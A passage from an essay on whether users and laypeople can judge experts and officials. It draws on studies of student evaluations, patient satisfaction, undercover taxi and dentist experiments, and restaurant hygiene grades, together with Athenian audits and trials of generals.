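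Professors tended to get higher ratings if their students did well in calculus, but lower ratings if their students did well later. Carrell and West ranked the professors on each measure and compared the rankings on a scale from 1, for perfect agreement, to −1, for exact reversal. The ratings correlated at 0.36 with calculus results and at −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the ratings. Less experienced teachers tended to get better results in calculus, while the students of senior professors did better afterwards. All the professors see the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that the newer ones may keep closer to it while the others teach a broader understanding.

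The students were doing better than Plato's children, although the result resembles the cook defeating the doctor. Those correlations come from a question about how effectively the instructor had helped them learn, and their answers tracked how well the professor's students could do calculus at the end of the course. They missed a benefit that had not yet arrived. Students normally rate a course when it finishes, so they are still partly forecasting its later value, like the guest before the banquet. A fairer test of the user argument would ask them to rate their calculus teacher again after a year of engineering.

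The effects were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, so a student who had trusted the ratings would not have lost much. All six of the rating questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later results, but only three of these relationships were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. In the abstract of an earlier version, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West said only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later results, which is a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict worse results.

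In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a negative relation between teachers' ratings and their effectiveness at Bocconi University in Milan, where students were also randomly assigned to teachers. In a working-paper version, they put the average gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43 percent of a standard deviation, which is large enough to matter to a student. They propose that effective teachers get low ratings because students rate a course by the satisfaction they got from it, and they support this by showing that ratings respond to the weather. Teachers don't control the weather, so some part of each rating must reflect how the student happened to feel. This fits Plato's comparison with children better than anything Carrell and West found.

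One could defend the students by arguing that later grades may be a poor measure of benefit. Universities have good records of them, but students may care more about other things. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga and colleagues matched Bocconi's records with Italian tax records and found that teachers' effects on grades and on earnings were only mildly correlated. So a student who gave a low rating to a teacher who improved his grades was not necessarily wrong about what would benefit him. He may have been, though, since the finding doesn't show that ratings follow earnings any better than they follow grades.

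### Patients and their doctors

Plato's example was medicine, and a much-discussed American study seemed to support him. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people over an average of 3.9 years. After adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care, they found that the most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8 percent more to treat in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission, and had a 26 percent higher risk of dying.

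Fenton and colleagues note that patients often request tests and drugs of little medical value, that doctors often agree, and that agreeing makes patients more satisfied. Unnecessary treatment carries risks, so it might account for some of the deaths. A doctor who practised like this would, like Plato's cook, be pleasing people rather than benefiting them.

But the study was observational, and the satisfied patients may have been sicker in ways the survey did not record. When Fenton and colleagues excluded people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor, the extra risk rose to 44 percent. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* and found a significant link only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, which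 suggests that the difference lay in the patients and not in their treatment.

That result is weaker than it sounds. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays 2015), a presentation by one of the co-authors, reports that the most satisfied patients had a 26 percent higher risk of an unpreventable death and a 23 percent higher risk of a preventable one. The two estimates hardly differ, and only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable, too few to distinguish the 23 percent increase from chance.

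Other results in the reanalysis weaken the original finding more. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year. Patients in the top quarter both times had a risk of death only 9 percent higher than those in the bottom quarter both times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the individual questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient predicted death, and Hays suggests that doctors may spend more time with sicker people.

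Several of the original researchers repeated the study with 92,952 people, counting deaths during each person's two years in the survey. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, found no relation between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for age, income and similar characteristics. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of dying. Adjusting further for smoking, disease and use of care made almost no difference. The link appeared only among women, and the researchers now suggest that some characteristic of the satisfied women may explain it. Perhaps people who rate their doctors generously also rate their own health generously, in which case adjusting for self-rated health would have compared satisfied patients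 with dissatisfied ones who were in fact healthier. Either way, these studies give little reason to think that patients are more likely to die because their doctors please them.

### When good ratings go with good care

Studies like these cannot separate the quality of the doctor from the temperament of the person rating him. One way round this is to average the ratings from a hospital's earlier patients and see what happens to other people who go there. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, did this with 546,700 emergency admissions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Several ambulance companies often serve the same area and favour different hospitals, and which company answers a call is largely luck. Similar patients from the same postal code therefore go to different hospitals more or less by chance.

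Patients whom an ambulance happened to take to a hospital with lower satisfaction scores were more likely to be readmitted and to die. Doyle and colleagues also give a simpler comparison that does not use the ambulances. In that comparison, a satisfaction score 10 points higher (the average was 67) went with a 30-day readmission rate 1.1 percentage points lower (the average was 15 percent) and a one-year death rate 0.6 points lower (the average was 37 percent).

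This is better evidence about users' judgment than the survey studies, and it is closer to an audit, in which many people's experiences contribute to a verdict on one official. Averaging removes much of the effect of individual temperament, as Aristotle's collective argument might suggest. But the evidence doesn't show that patients can recognise good medicine. Hospital surveys ask about things like clean wards, pain relief and staff communication, and a hospital run well enough to get these right may also be good at treating strokes. The ratings would then be a useful sign of clinical quality even if no patient had observed it, at least until hospitals found easier ways to raise their scores.

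Other research mostly links patient satisfaction to good care. In *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature and concluded that better patient experience is associated with better clinical outcomes and greater safety in hospitals. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* (2021) found that counties where people gave health facilities lower ratings online had higher death rates, although people in unhealthy places may also rate similar facilities more harshly. In *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026) reviewed hospital studies from 2007 to 2022, but their synthesis is qualitative, so it does not give a single estimate of how closely experience and outcomes are related.

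Patients' ratings of hospitals may be a better guide than students' ratings of professors, probably because the things that please patients often also help them heal. A nurse who checks on a patient every hour is reassuring and also notices an infection early. In a calculus course, spending an hour on likely exam questions pleases students but leaves less time for material that would have helped them more the following year. Plato's doctor is in the professor's position, since his cures hurt. If this explanation is right, users' verdicts are least reliable where someone can please them now by depriving them of a later benefit. Ratings of an AI assistant's answers may be unreliable for the same reason when people give them right after reading.

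On some matters, the experience and the benefit are nearly the same. Hays argues that patients are the best source of information on whether doctors communicated well and whether care was available when patients needed it. Citizens can similarly tell whether a magistrate kept them waiting or demanded a bribe. They are less able to judge a new harbour or a change in the coinage, whose benefits may take years to appear. An audit at the end of the magistrate's term would then come too early, like a student's rating at the end of a calculus course.

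## How did Athens hold officials to account for results?

Ordinary Athenians judged their officials at several points, including the audit that Aristotle defends in *Politics* III.11. They also vetted officials before their terms began, voted during the year on whether to keep them, and could impeach them at any time. The fullest account is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or, more probably, one of his students wrote around 330 BC. By then the city had gone well beyond Solon's arrangement, and a poor man could become a treasurer of Athena by lot, although the law still reserved that post for the richest class.

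### Before, during and after office

Every official had to pass a check before taking up his post, usually in a court. The nine archons, the senior civil magistrates, went before the Council of Five Hundred and then a court. The examiners asked each archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs were, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on campaign. They then invited accusations and voted. None of these questions concerned whether he could do the job, so the examiners didn't have to make the kind of forecast that Plato thought laymen made badly. The Assembly did have to forecast when it chose generals. Harris notes in *The Rule of Law and Military Organisation in the Greek Polis* that the Athenians elected generals instead of drawing lots because they knew the post took expertise.

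The Athenians divided the official year into ten periods of about five weeks. In each, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duties properly. A general who lost this vote stood trial. If the court convicted him, it also decided his punishment, and if it acquitted him, he resumed his command. Morassi (2022), in *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, points out that the evidence for these regular votes comes only from the fourth century.

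Officials leaving office faced a two-stage audit, as Faraguna explains in *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents*. Ten auditors, chosen by lot, first went through the official's accounts and brought him before a court. Anyone with a complaint about his conduct then had three days to take it to an examiner, who sat in public during market hours beside the statue of his tribe's hero. The accuser wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought fitting. If the examiner found the charge convincing, he passed it on, and in public cases a jury made the final decision. The second stage came closest to the user argument because it let a man cheated by a magistrate bring his own experience to the audit.

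Impeachment dealt with the gravest charges, such as plotting against the democracy, betraying the city's forces, or taking money to give the people bad advice, and it could end in death. Lesser penalties could still ruin a man. Jones discusses laws, inscribed on stone, that set fines of 10,000 drachmas for officials or punished a whole board together. At the early fourth-century rate of three obols a meeting, a citizen would have had to attend the Assembly 20,000 times to earn that much.

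The jurors were citizens over thirty, chosen by lot. Cammack says 500 were enough to try a political charge, and Pericles faced 1,500 when tried over his accounts. Jurors gave no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody could appeal against them. The *Constitution* approves of large bodies because they are harder to bribe than small ones. It also records that a jury took over decisions about the plans for public buildings after the Council had shown favouritism. Both are reasons to trust jurors' honesty, and would justify lay juries even if the user argument were false.

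### Accounts and campaigns

Jurors could judge how officials had handled money largely from documents. Officials who looked after public treasure handed it over to their successors and had lists of it carved on stone, so a court could compare what a man had received with what he passed on. An official found guilty of embezzlement or taking bribes had to pay ten times the sum. An official found guilty of a lesser offence paid the assessed amount, or double if he was late.

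Even here the courts could make serious mistakes. The speechwriter Antiphon says that in the mid-fifth century the Athenians condemned a board of ten treasurers over missing money. They had executed nine, and the tenth was awaiting death, when somebody discovered how the money had really been lost. Antiphon is the only source and gives few details, so the story may not be true, but he evidently expected a jury to believe it.

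In at least one case, Athens paid officials by results without asking for reasons. The Council supervised the building of warships, and anyone could see whether a ship was finished. If the Council failed to hand over the finished ships to the next year's Council, its members lost their customary bonus.

Campaigns were harder to judge, because generals often had few instructions to be judged against. Morassi finds that only six of the mandates collected by the historian Debra Hamel, fewer than a quarter, told generals in detail how to proceed. When the Assembly sent three generals to Sicily in 415 BC, it gave them some specific aims and told them to do whatever they judged best for Athens. Jurors therefore had to give considerable weight to what a general had achieved.

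But the usual charges were treason and bribery, not failure, so accusers treated the failure as evidence of the crime. In 424 BC three generals came home from an earlier expedition to Sicily after the cities there made peace. The Athenians exiled two and fined the third for taking bribes to leave when they could have conquered the island. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, thought success had made his fellow citizens expect the impossible. He was not neutral, since he was a general himself and went into exile after arriving too late to save Amphipolis.

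It is hard to say how often generals faced trial, let alone how often juries convicted them. Kucharski (2026) reports that historians have counted about 130 impeachments of all kinds, but only 17 are reliably attested if Harris is right about the procedure. Historians also discuss possible audit cases involving seven generals between 428 and 423 BC, when Athens had sixty generalships to fill. Some of these cases are doubtful, and ancient writers had little reason to mention uneventful audits. These numbers suggest that a general had to take the risk of trial seriously, but they aren't enough to calculate a conviction rate.

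### The generals of Arginusae

In 406 BC eight Athenian generals defeated the Spartan fleet off the Arginusae islands, near the coast of Asia Minor. Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, puts the enemy's losses at about seventy ships and Athens' at twenty-five, with most of their crews. After the battle the generals sailed to shore. One wanted the whole fleet to rescue the survivors, another wanted it all to attack the Spartan ships still blockading Mytilene, and a third proposed splitting it to do both. They left forty-seven ships for the rescue, under captains who included Theramenes and Thrasybulus, and planned to take the rest to Mytilene. Then a storm stopped both operations, and the men in the water drowned.

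The Assembly deposed the generals, and six of them came home. Theramenes accused them of abandoning the survivors and produced a letter in which they had blamed only the storm. The generals replied that they had assigned the rescue to him and the other captains, but that they would not blame the captains either, because the storm had made a rescue impossible. Their pilots confirmed this. According to Xenophon, the generals were close to persuading the Assembly when it grew too dark to count hands.

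A family festival took place before the next meeting. Xenophon alleges that Theramenes and his friends used it to recruit men who came to the Assembly with shaven heads and in mourning, posing as relatives of the dead, and that they bribed a man called Callixeinus to accuse the generals in the Council. The Council then proposed that the Assembly judge all eight by a single vote, with death as the penalty. One survivor testified that he had floated to safety on a meal-tub, and that the drowning men had asked him to report that the generals had not picked them up. When a few citizens challenged the proposal as unlawful, the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing what they wanted. All the presiding officers except Socrates gave in.

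Euryptolemus, a relative of one of the generals, asked for separate trials. He argued that the men sent against the enemy should answer for that task and the men sent to the rescue for theirs, although the storm excused both. One of the accused had escaped on a disabled ship and needed rescuing himself. The Assembly voted for separate trials, but after an objection it voted again and chose the Council's proposal. It condemned all eight generals and had the six in Athens executed. "Not long afterwards the Athenians repented," Xenophon writes, and they voted to prosecute those who had deceived them. Callixeinus escaped before his trial and later returned to Athens, where he starved to death, hated by everyone.

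The man on the meal-tub had experienced the result as directly as any user could. He knew that no ship had come, but from the water he couldn't have known whether a general, a captain or the weather was to blame. The Assembly needed to decide that, and it couldn't do so with a single vote on all eight generals. Separate trials might have found some real fault. The generals had held a discussion on shore while men were drowning, and a court could have asked the pilots whether there had been time to start the rescue before the storm.

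The case is weaker evidence against lay juries than it looks, because the Assembly rather than a jury tried the generals. Cammack notes that a faction could pack the Assembly by turning up, and gives the mourners as an example. That was much harder in a court, where jurors were chosen by lot.

Historians disagree about whether the Athenians did anything wrong in the Arginousai trial. Harris calls it the greatest miscarriage of justice in Athenian history. Gish, whose view Kapellos (2019) discusses in *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial*, sees nothing illegal in the trial and no sign that the Athenians regretted it. Gish relies on a speech from about three years later, in which the orator Lysias cites the executions as a precedent for severity. Kapellos replies that Lysias was trying to convict a member of a murderous oligarchy and would have hurt his case by admitting that the earlier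 trial was unlawful. Xenophon was biased too, since he had little sympathy for democracy and clearly wanted the generals to seem innocent. But even if the procedure was legal, it could not show which generals, if any, were at fault.

### Can one judge advice by how it turns out?

The Athenians also prosecuted people for the advice they gave. In 427 BC the Assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, which had rebelled, and reopened the question the next day. Diodotus, who spoke against the killing, complained that speakers were "responsible advisers" and voters "irresponsible listeners" (Thucydides 3.43). He argued that voters would decide more carefully if they suffered alongside the speakers whose advice they followed. Instead, when things went badly, they punished the adviser for a mistake they had all shared and forgave themselves. The Athenians did much the same after Arginusae, when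 they turned on Callixeinus for a motion they had passed.

The central fact about Athenian accountability, according to Landauer's *Dangerous Counsel*, is that officials answered to the people, while the people, as jurors and assembly members, answered to no one. Abdel-Nour and Cook (2014) take a more forgiving view in *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens*, arguing that ordinary citizens' role in the Assembly and the courts implicitly required them to justify their decisions, if only to an imagined audience.

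Diodotus also exaggerates a little. Nobody could punish the voters, but they did suffer for bad decisions, because they rowed in the fleet and lost sons in it, much as Aristotle's guest has to eat the dinner. Unlike the guest, though, they had often voted for the policy whose results they were judging, which gave them a motive to blame whoever had proposed it.

The orator Demosthenes gave the best-known reply to people who judge advice by its outcome. He had urged Athens to resist Philip of Macedon, who crushed the Athenians and their allies at Chaeronea in 338 BC. When Ctesiphon proposed to honour Demosthenes with a gold crown, Aeschines, a rival of Demosthenes, prosecuted Ctesiphon, partly on the ground that Demosthenes had not yet passed an audit. The case reached court in 330 BC, and Demosthenes defended his whole career in *On the Crown* (1926 translation).

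Demosthenes argues (18.189–194) that an honest adviser commits himself before the event and accepts responsibility, while a malicious critic keeps quiet and complains afterwards. If anyone can name, even now, a better course that was open to Athens then, Demosthenes will admit that he should have seen it. If nobody can, he chose the best policy available, which is all an adviser can do, because the gods decide the outcome. He compares himself to a shipowner who fully equips his vessel and then loses it in a storm. Nobody would blame the owner, who was not steering the ship, just as Demosthenes was not in command at Chaeronea.

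Demosthenes is asking for a demanding form of process-based accountability. He lets his critics use hindsight to find options he missed, and objects only to their using it to blame him for bad luck. Jurors who are not experts can apply this test if somebody sets out the alternatives for them, as Aeschines had every reason to do. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes, so the jury was able to look past a disastrous result. It may also have had a less admirable motive. Demosthenes warned the jurors that condemning his policy would mean saying they had been wrong to adopt it, so the vanity that Diodotus complained of may have helped to save an adviser.

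### Was the threat of trial worth its cost?

Greek cities used the audit, among other measures, to keep successful generals from becoming tyrants, but Harris thinks it often made the cities worse at fighting wars. Athens lost commanders it needed when it killed or exiled the victors of Arginusae, and a year later their replacements lost the entire fleet. In the 350s, Timotheus and another experienced general refused to join an attack they considered too risky. Their colleague attacked anyway, was defeated, accused them both of treason, and got Timotheus convicted. One source for this is Isocrates, who was Timotheus' teacher and friend. Harris contrasts Athens with modern democracies, which try military offences before military courts, much as Aristotle's objector wanted doctors to answer to doctors.

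Good results could also excuse bad conduct. In 369 BC the Thebans tried their generals Epaminondas and Pelopidas for keeping their commands four months longer than the law allowed. The two had used the time to invade Spartan territory and free Messenia, and the court acquitted them. According to Kapellos, Todd and Elster, in *Accountability in Athenian Politics*, think the Athenians similarly gave more weight to results than to good intentions or extenuating circumstances.

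Morassi is more sympathetic to the Athenians. The Assembly could not supervise a campaign overseas, so it had to give its generals considerable freedom, and he suggests that harsh trials afterwards made sense as a way to minimize abuse and selfishness. This is plausible, since no general made himself sole ruler of Athens from the creation of the board of ten generals around 500 BC until Macedon ended the democracy in 322. Annual terms and shared command may deserve as much of the credit as the audit, however. Morassi's argument explains why Athens needed a real sanction, and a trial in a popular court was certainly one. But it does not explain why men whose only fault was bad luck should have been punished, since the threat of punishment encourages good conduct only if good conduct makes punishment less likely.

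People could also use the sanction for private ends. In one of Antiphon's speeches, the speaker accuses his opponent of blackmailing officials when they presented their accounts. The Athenians knew about this danger, and once a year the Assembly heard complaints against malicious prosecutors.

The general Nicias's fear of such accusers affected how he fought. In 413 BC, when the siege of Syracuse was failing, his colleague Demosthenes (not the orator) wanted to withdraw. Nicias refused, partly because he expected the Athenians to put them on trial. As Morassi observes, Demosthenes faced the same danger and still wanted to leave, so the threat of a trial did not force Nicias to stay. The army remained until it was too late to escape, and the Syracusans destroyed it. In Thucydides' account, Nicias says that the voters at home would not have seen the facts for themselves and would believe any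 clever speaker. He also distrusted the soldiers, who had seen the facts. He predicted that many who were now crying out about their danger would claim, once home, that their generals had taken bribes to retreat.

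## Which results can a non-expert see at all?

Nicias distrusted the voters at home because they had not seen his campaign. A user is closer to the facts than those voters were, but using something does not reveal everything about it. After dinner, a guest knows whether he liked the food but probably does not know whether the cook washed his hands. Economists classify goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality, and these classes help to show which results an ordinary citizen can judge.

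### What a diner can find out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using them.

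A diner can judge some qualities of a meal before he orders, by reading the prices and looking at the portions on other tables. He has to eat the fish to learn how it tastes. Even afterwards he can't tell whether the kitchen was clean, and if he falls ill two days later, he may well blame the wrong restaurant. He also can't tell whether years of such dinners will damage his heart.

Aristotle's guest is judging an experience quality, and the user argument applies best to qualities of this kind. Having eaten at a restaurant gives the guest no advantage in judging portion size, which anyone can see through the window, and little in judging the kitchen's cleanliness, unless something goes badly wrong. The guest knows more than a passer-by only about qualities like taste.

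The diner knows he wants a clean kitchen, even if he can't see whether the kitchen is clean. A motorist whose car has broken down may not know what repair he needs, and has to ask the mechanic who will sell it to him.

### When the seller decides what the customer needs

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways such a seller can exploit his customer. He can undertreat, doing a simple repair when the car needs a complex one. He can overtreat, doing a complex repair when a simple one would do. Or he can overcharge, doing a simple repair and billing for a complex one.

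How a dishonest mechanic cheats depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic €50 and a major one €200. If the customer pays only once the car runs, the mechanic can't get away with doing too little. But when the minor repair is enough, he can do that and bill for the major one, since actually doing the major one would cost him €150 more for the same payment. If the customer asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can't charge for a part he didn't replace, but he may replace one that was still good if the bigger job earns him more.

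In the last two cases the customer drives away in a working car and sees no reason to complain. As a user, he will notice if a mechanic did too little, but not if the mechanic did or charged too much. The same is probably true of much of what governments do. Citizens will notice if a sea wall fails, but if it is twice as high as the city needed, they will consider it a success.

Markets for such services can still work, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out three conditions under which sellers have an incentive to be honest. First, the customers are alike. Second, diagnosis and repair are so closely tied that customers in effect have the repair done wherever the fault was diagnosed. Third, either the customer can verify what the seller did, or the seller is liable if a cheap repair fails to solve the problem.

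Under these conditions, customers can tell from the advertised prices what the mechanic will be tempted to do. If he charges €90 for the minor repair and €300 for the major one, he earns €40 on the minor repair and €100 on the major one, so they will expect him to recommend the major one every time. If he charges €110 and €260, he earns €60 either way and gains nothing by lying. Customers who cannot check his work, but can hold him liable, are better off paying one flat price for getting the car to run, because he will then choose the cheapest repair that works.

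So a customer who knows the prices and can tell whether the car runs doesn't need a mechanic's knowledge, because the way the mechanic is paid removes his reason to recommend the wrong repair. Rules that keep doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe serve a similar purpose. A city can apply the idea to its officials, for instance by making sure that whoever decides whether the harbour needs dredging doesn't own the dredgers.

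But real markets seldom meet all the conditions. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) write that equal profit margins on all medical treatments are appealing in theory but impossible to put into practice. Customers can't report how often experts take advantage of them, so several groups of economists have sent people to pose as customers to find out.

### Undercover in taxis and dentists' chairs

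A taxi passenger in a strange city can see that he has arrived, but not whether the driver took the shortest route. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) tested what drivers in Athens do with this advantage. Five experimenters, travelling in groups of three, took 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). In each group, one passenger just named the destination in Greek. Another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek fare system either. Hidden GPS devices recorded each passenger's route, so the researchers could work out the correct fare.

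On average, drivers took the two passengers who claimed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as those of the apparent locals. They overcharged about one in five of the English speakers, for example by adding bogus surcharges, but only about one in twenty of the others. Most drivers were honest with everybody. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part of a taxi fare rewards drivers for finishing quickly and picking up someone else. That incentive was weak in Athens. According to a 2011 version of the taxi study, the fixed part was €1.16, less than a driver earned from two kilometres of daytime driving.

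The passengers who seemed to be locals didn't check the route. They were safer because the driver thought they could, and they appeared to know the streets of Athens rather than how to drive a taxi. Aristotle's educated layman, who has studied an art without practising it, may protect himself in the same way. This supports popular audits of matters that citizens know from daily life, but it doesn't help people in the position of the foreign passenger.

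A later experiment bears more directly on public services. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers make it clear that somebody else was paying. Quartz, a business news site, reports that on half of the 400 rides, the experimenters asked for a receipt and said that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers were 17 percent more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares were 7 percent higher. Aristotle's guest can judge the dinner as well as anyone, but he isn't paying either, so he has little reason to ask what it cost. A citizen who uses a service paid for from the common treasury is in much the same position.

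A phone can give a passenger some of a local's knowledge by showing him the route, but it doesn't remove the driver's temptation to take a longer one. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi compared matched taxi and Uber trips and found that taxi drivers detoured by about 7 percent on airport routes, and by more with passengers from out of town. Uber drivers were more likely to detour on these routes when high demand had pushed up the fare.

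A patient can't check a dentist's advice the way a passenger can check a taxi route on a map. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one test patient, always with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly selected dentists in Switzerland. He had slight decay that had not gone deeper than the enamel. Four dentists who advised the researchers said it should not be drilled, in line with the Swiss guidelines. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 percent, recommended treatment that he didn't need, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they listed 13 different teeth.

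Some of this may have been honest error, since dentists who only wanted money would hardly have disagreed so much about which teeth to fill. But money seems to have mattered too. Dentists who could offer an early appointment, and so presumably had time to spare, were more likely to recommend unnecessary work. Each extra day of waiting reduced the likelihood by more than a percentage point.

If the patient had agreed to the fillings, he would probably have gone home satisfied and free of pain, though his teeth would not have hurt without the fillings either. Aristotle's objector is right about this case, because only other dentists could see that the work was unnecessary. But the objector wanted practitioners to answer to their peers, and more than a quarter of these peers gave bad advice. The four advisers were better judges partly because they would not be doing the fillings themselves.

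On some visits the patient mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to a website for a second opinion, but this made no significant difference to the advice he got. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which a hint from the patient did matter. When test patients with flu-like symptoms hinted that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, the share who were prescribed them fell from 64 to 39 percent. A layman can learn a general fact about antibiotics and use it with any doctor, but he can't know whether his own tooth needs filling unless he can read his X-ray.

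### Which public services can users judge?

Public services vary just as much in what people can see of them. In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) divided government agencies according to whether their managers can observe what the staff do and whether they can observe the results.

Both the work and its results are visible in what Wilson called production agencies, such as the one that pays American retirement pensions. A manager can count the claims clerks process and check that the payments go out. A pensioner can judge much of this too, since he knows whether the money arrived and how long he waited. But if he can't follow the formula, he won't know whether the amount is right, like the foreigner reading the taxi meter.

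An army in peacetime is a procedural agency. Its commanders can watch the drills and inspect the equipment, but nobody knows whether it would win a war until it fights one. Citizens learn very little about how good the army is from living in safety, because it may have deterred an enemy or there may have been no enemy planning to attack. Accountability therefore has to focus on process, meaning whether the soldiers trained and the money went where it should have.

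The same army becomes a craft agency when it goes to war. Headquarters can no longer see what each unit is doing, but it can see who holds the hill at the end of the day. The Athenian Assembly was in this position with its generals in Sicily, and so is a dinner guest, who tastes the meal without seeing the cook prepare it. A citizen's verdict is worth most with craft agencies, because their results are visible and there is little else to judge them by.

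Wilson's last type is the coping agency, where managers can observe neither the work nor its results. A head teacher can't sit in every classroom, and can't easily tell how much of what a child knows came from the teacher. Diplomats hold their conversations in private, and when a war doesn't break out, there is little evidence of who prevented it.

Wilson was writing about managers, and citizens don't always see the same things. Parents hear about the classroom every evening, so they may know that a teacher shouts at the children long before the head teacher does. That is worth reporting, though parents, like the students who rated their calculus professors, may misjudge how much the children are learning. Users of a coping agency can therefore give good evidence about how officials treat them even if they can't judge well what the agency achieves.

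The classification is also less firm than its four categories suggest. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* observes that scholars often rely on it, although nobody had systematically measured its two dimensions at any level of government. Most agencies also do several kinds of work. In *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson compares a motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a McDonald's. Customers of either can say how long they stood in line. But a public agency, unlike the restaurant, must serve goals it did not choose. One of a registry's goals is presumably to keep dangerous drivers off the road. Other drivers can say how well it does that, but a customer can't tell from getting his licence in five minutes.

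### Putting a grade in the restaurant window

If users can't see a quality for themselves, someone who can might tell them. Los Angeles County tried this with the cleanliness of restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection result as a letter grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

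Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after hygiene grades were introduced for restaurants. Diners also began to respond to hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue, but now an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20 percent.

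Jin and Leslie needed the hospital figures to interpret the scores. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous, and only cleaner kitchens would keep people out of hospital. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York and South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since Jin and Leslie's study. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

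Those researchers, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, published *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* in 2019. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella back to 1964, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large farm. Northern California largely escaped the outbreak, so it made a poor comparison. As the outbreak faded, illness would have fallen faster in Los Angeles than in the north, with or without restaurant grades.

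In 1998, the rate of salmonella fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had the outbreak but no grades. Ho and colleagues also reran the original analysis as though the rest of Southern California had introduced grades that year. They found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

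In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but conceded that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that a local rule would then have had to protect ten counties at once, and in the first three months, before inspectors could have reached most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a much better explanation for the decline, which started in 1994, well before the grades.

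This doesn't show that grades are useless. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that sounder methods may fail to detect even a substantial benefit. They did not re-examine the other two findings, on scores and revenue, so diners do still seem to use the grades. But without the hospital evidence, it is harder to rule out that inspectors simply became more generous. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 percent by 2003, and that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

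A diner who chooses a restaurant for the A grade in its window is relying on an inspector who has been in the kitchen rather than on his own experience of eating there. This concedes something to Aristotle's objector, since an expert now does the judging. But the diner can still punish a bad restaurant by eating elsewhere. Athens similarly divided audits between auditors and a jury, although it did not choose the auditors for their skill. The arrangement is only as good as the inspectors, and diners can see neither the kitchen nor how well the inspectors do their work.

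Los Angeles voters could not easily have judged the supervisors who introduced the grades, either. A voter who thought in 1999 that fewer people were getting food poisoning would have been right, but would probably have been wrong to credit the county government.

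## Can voters tell good government from good luck?

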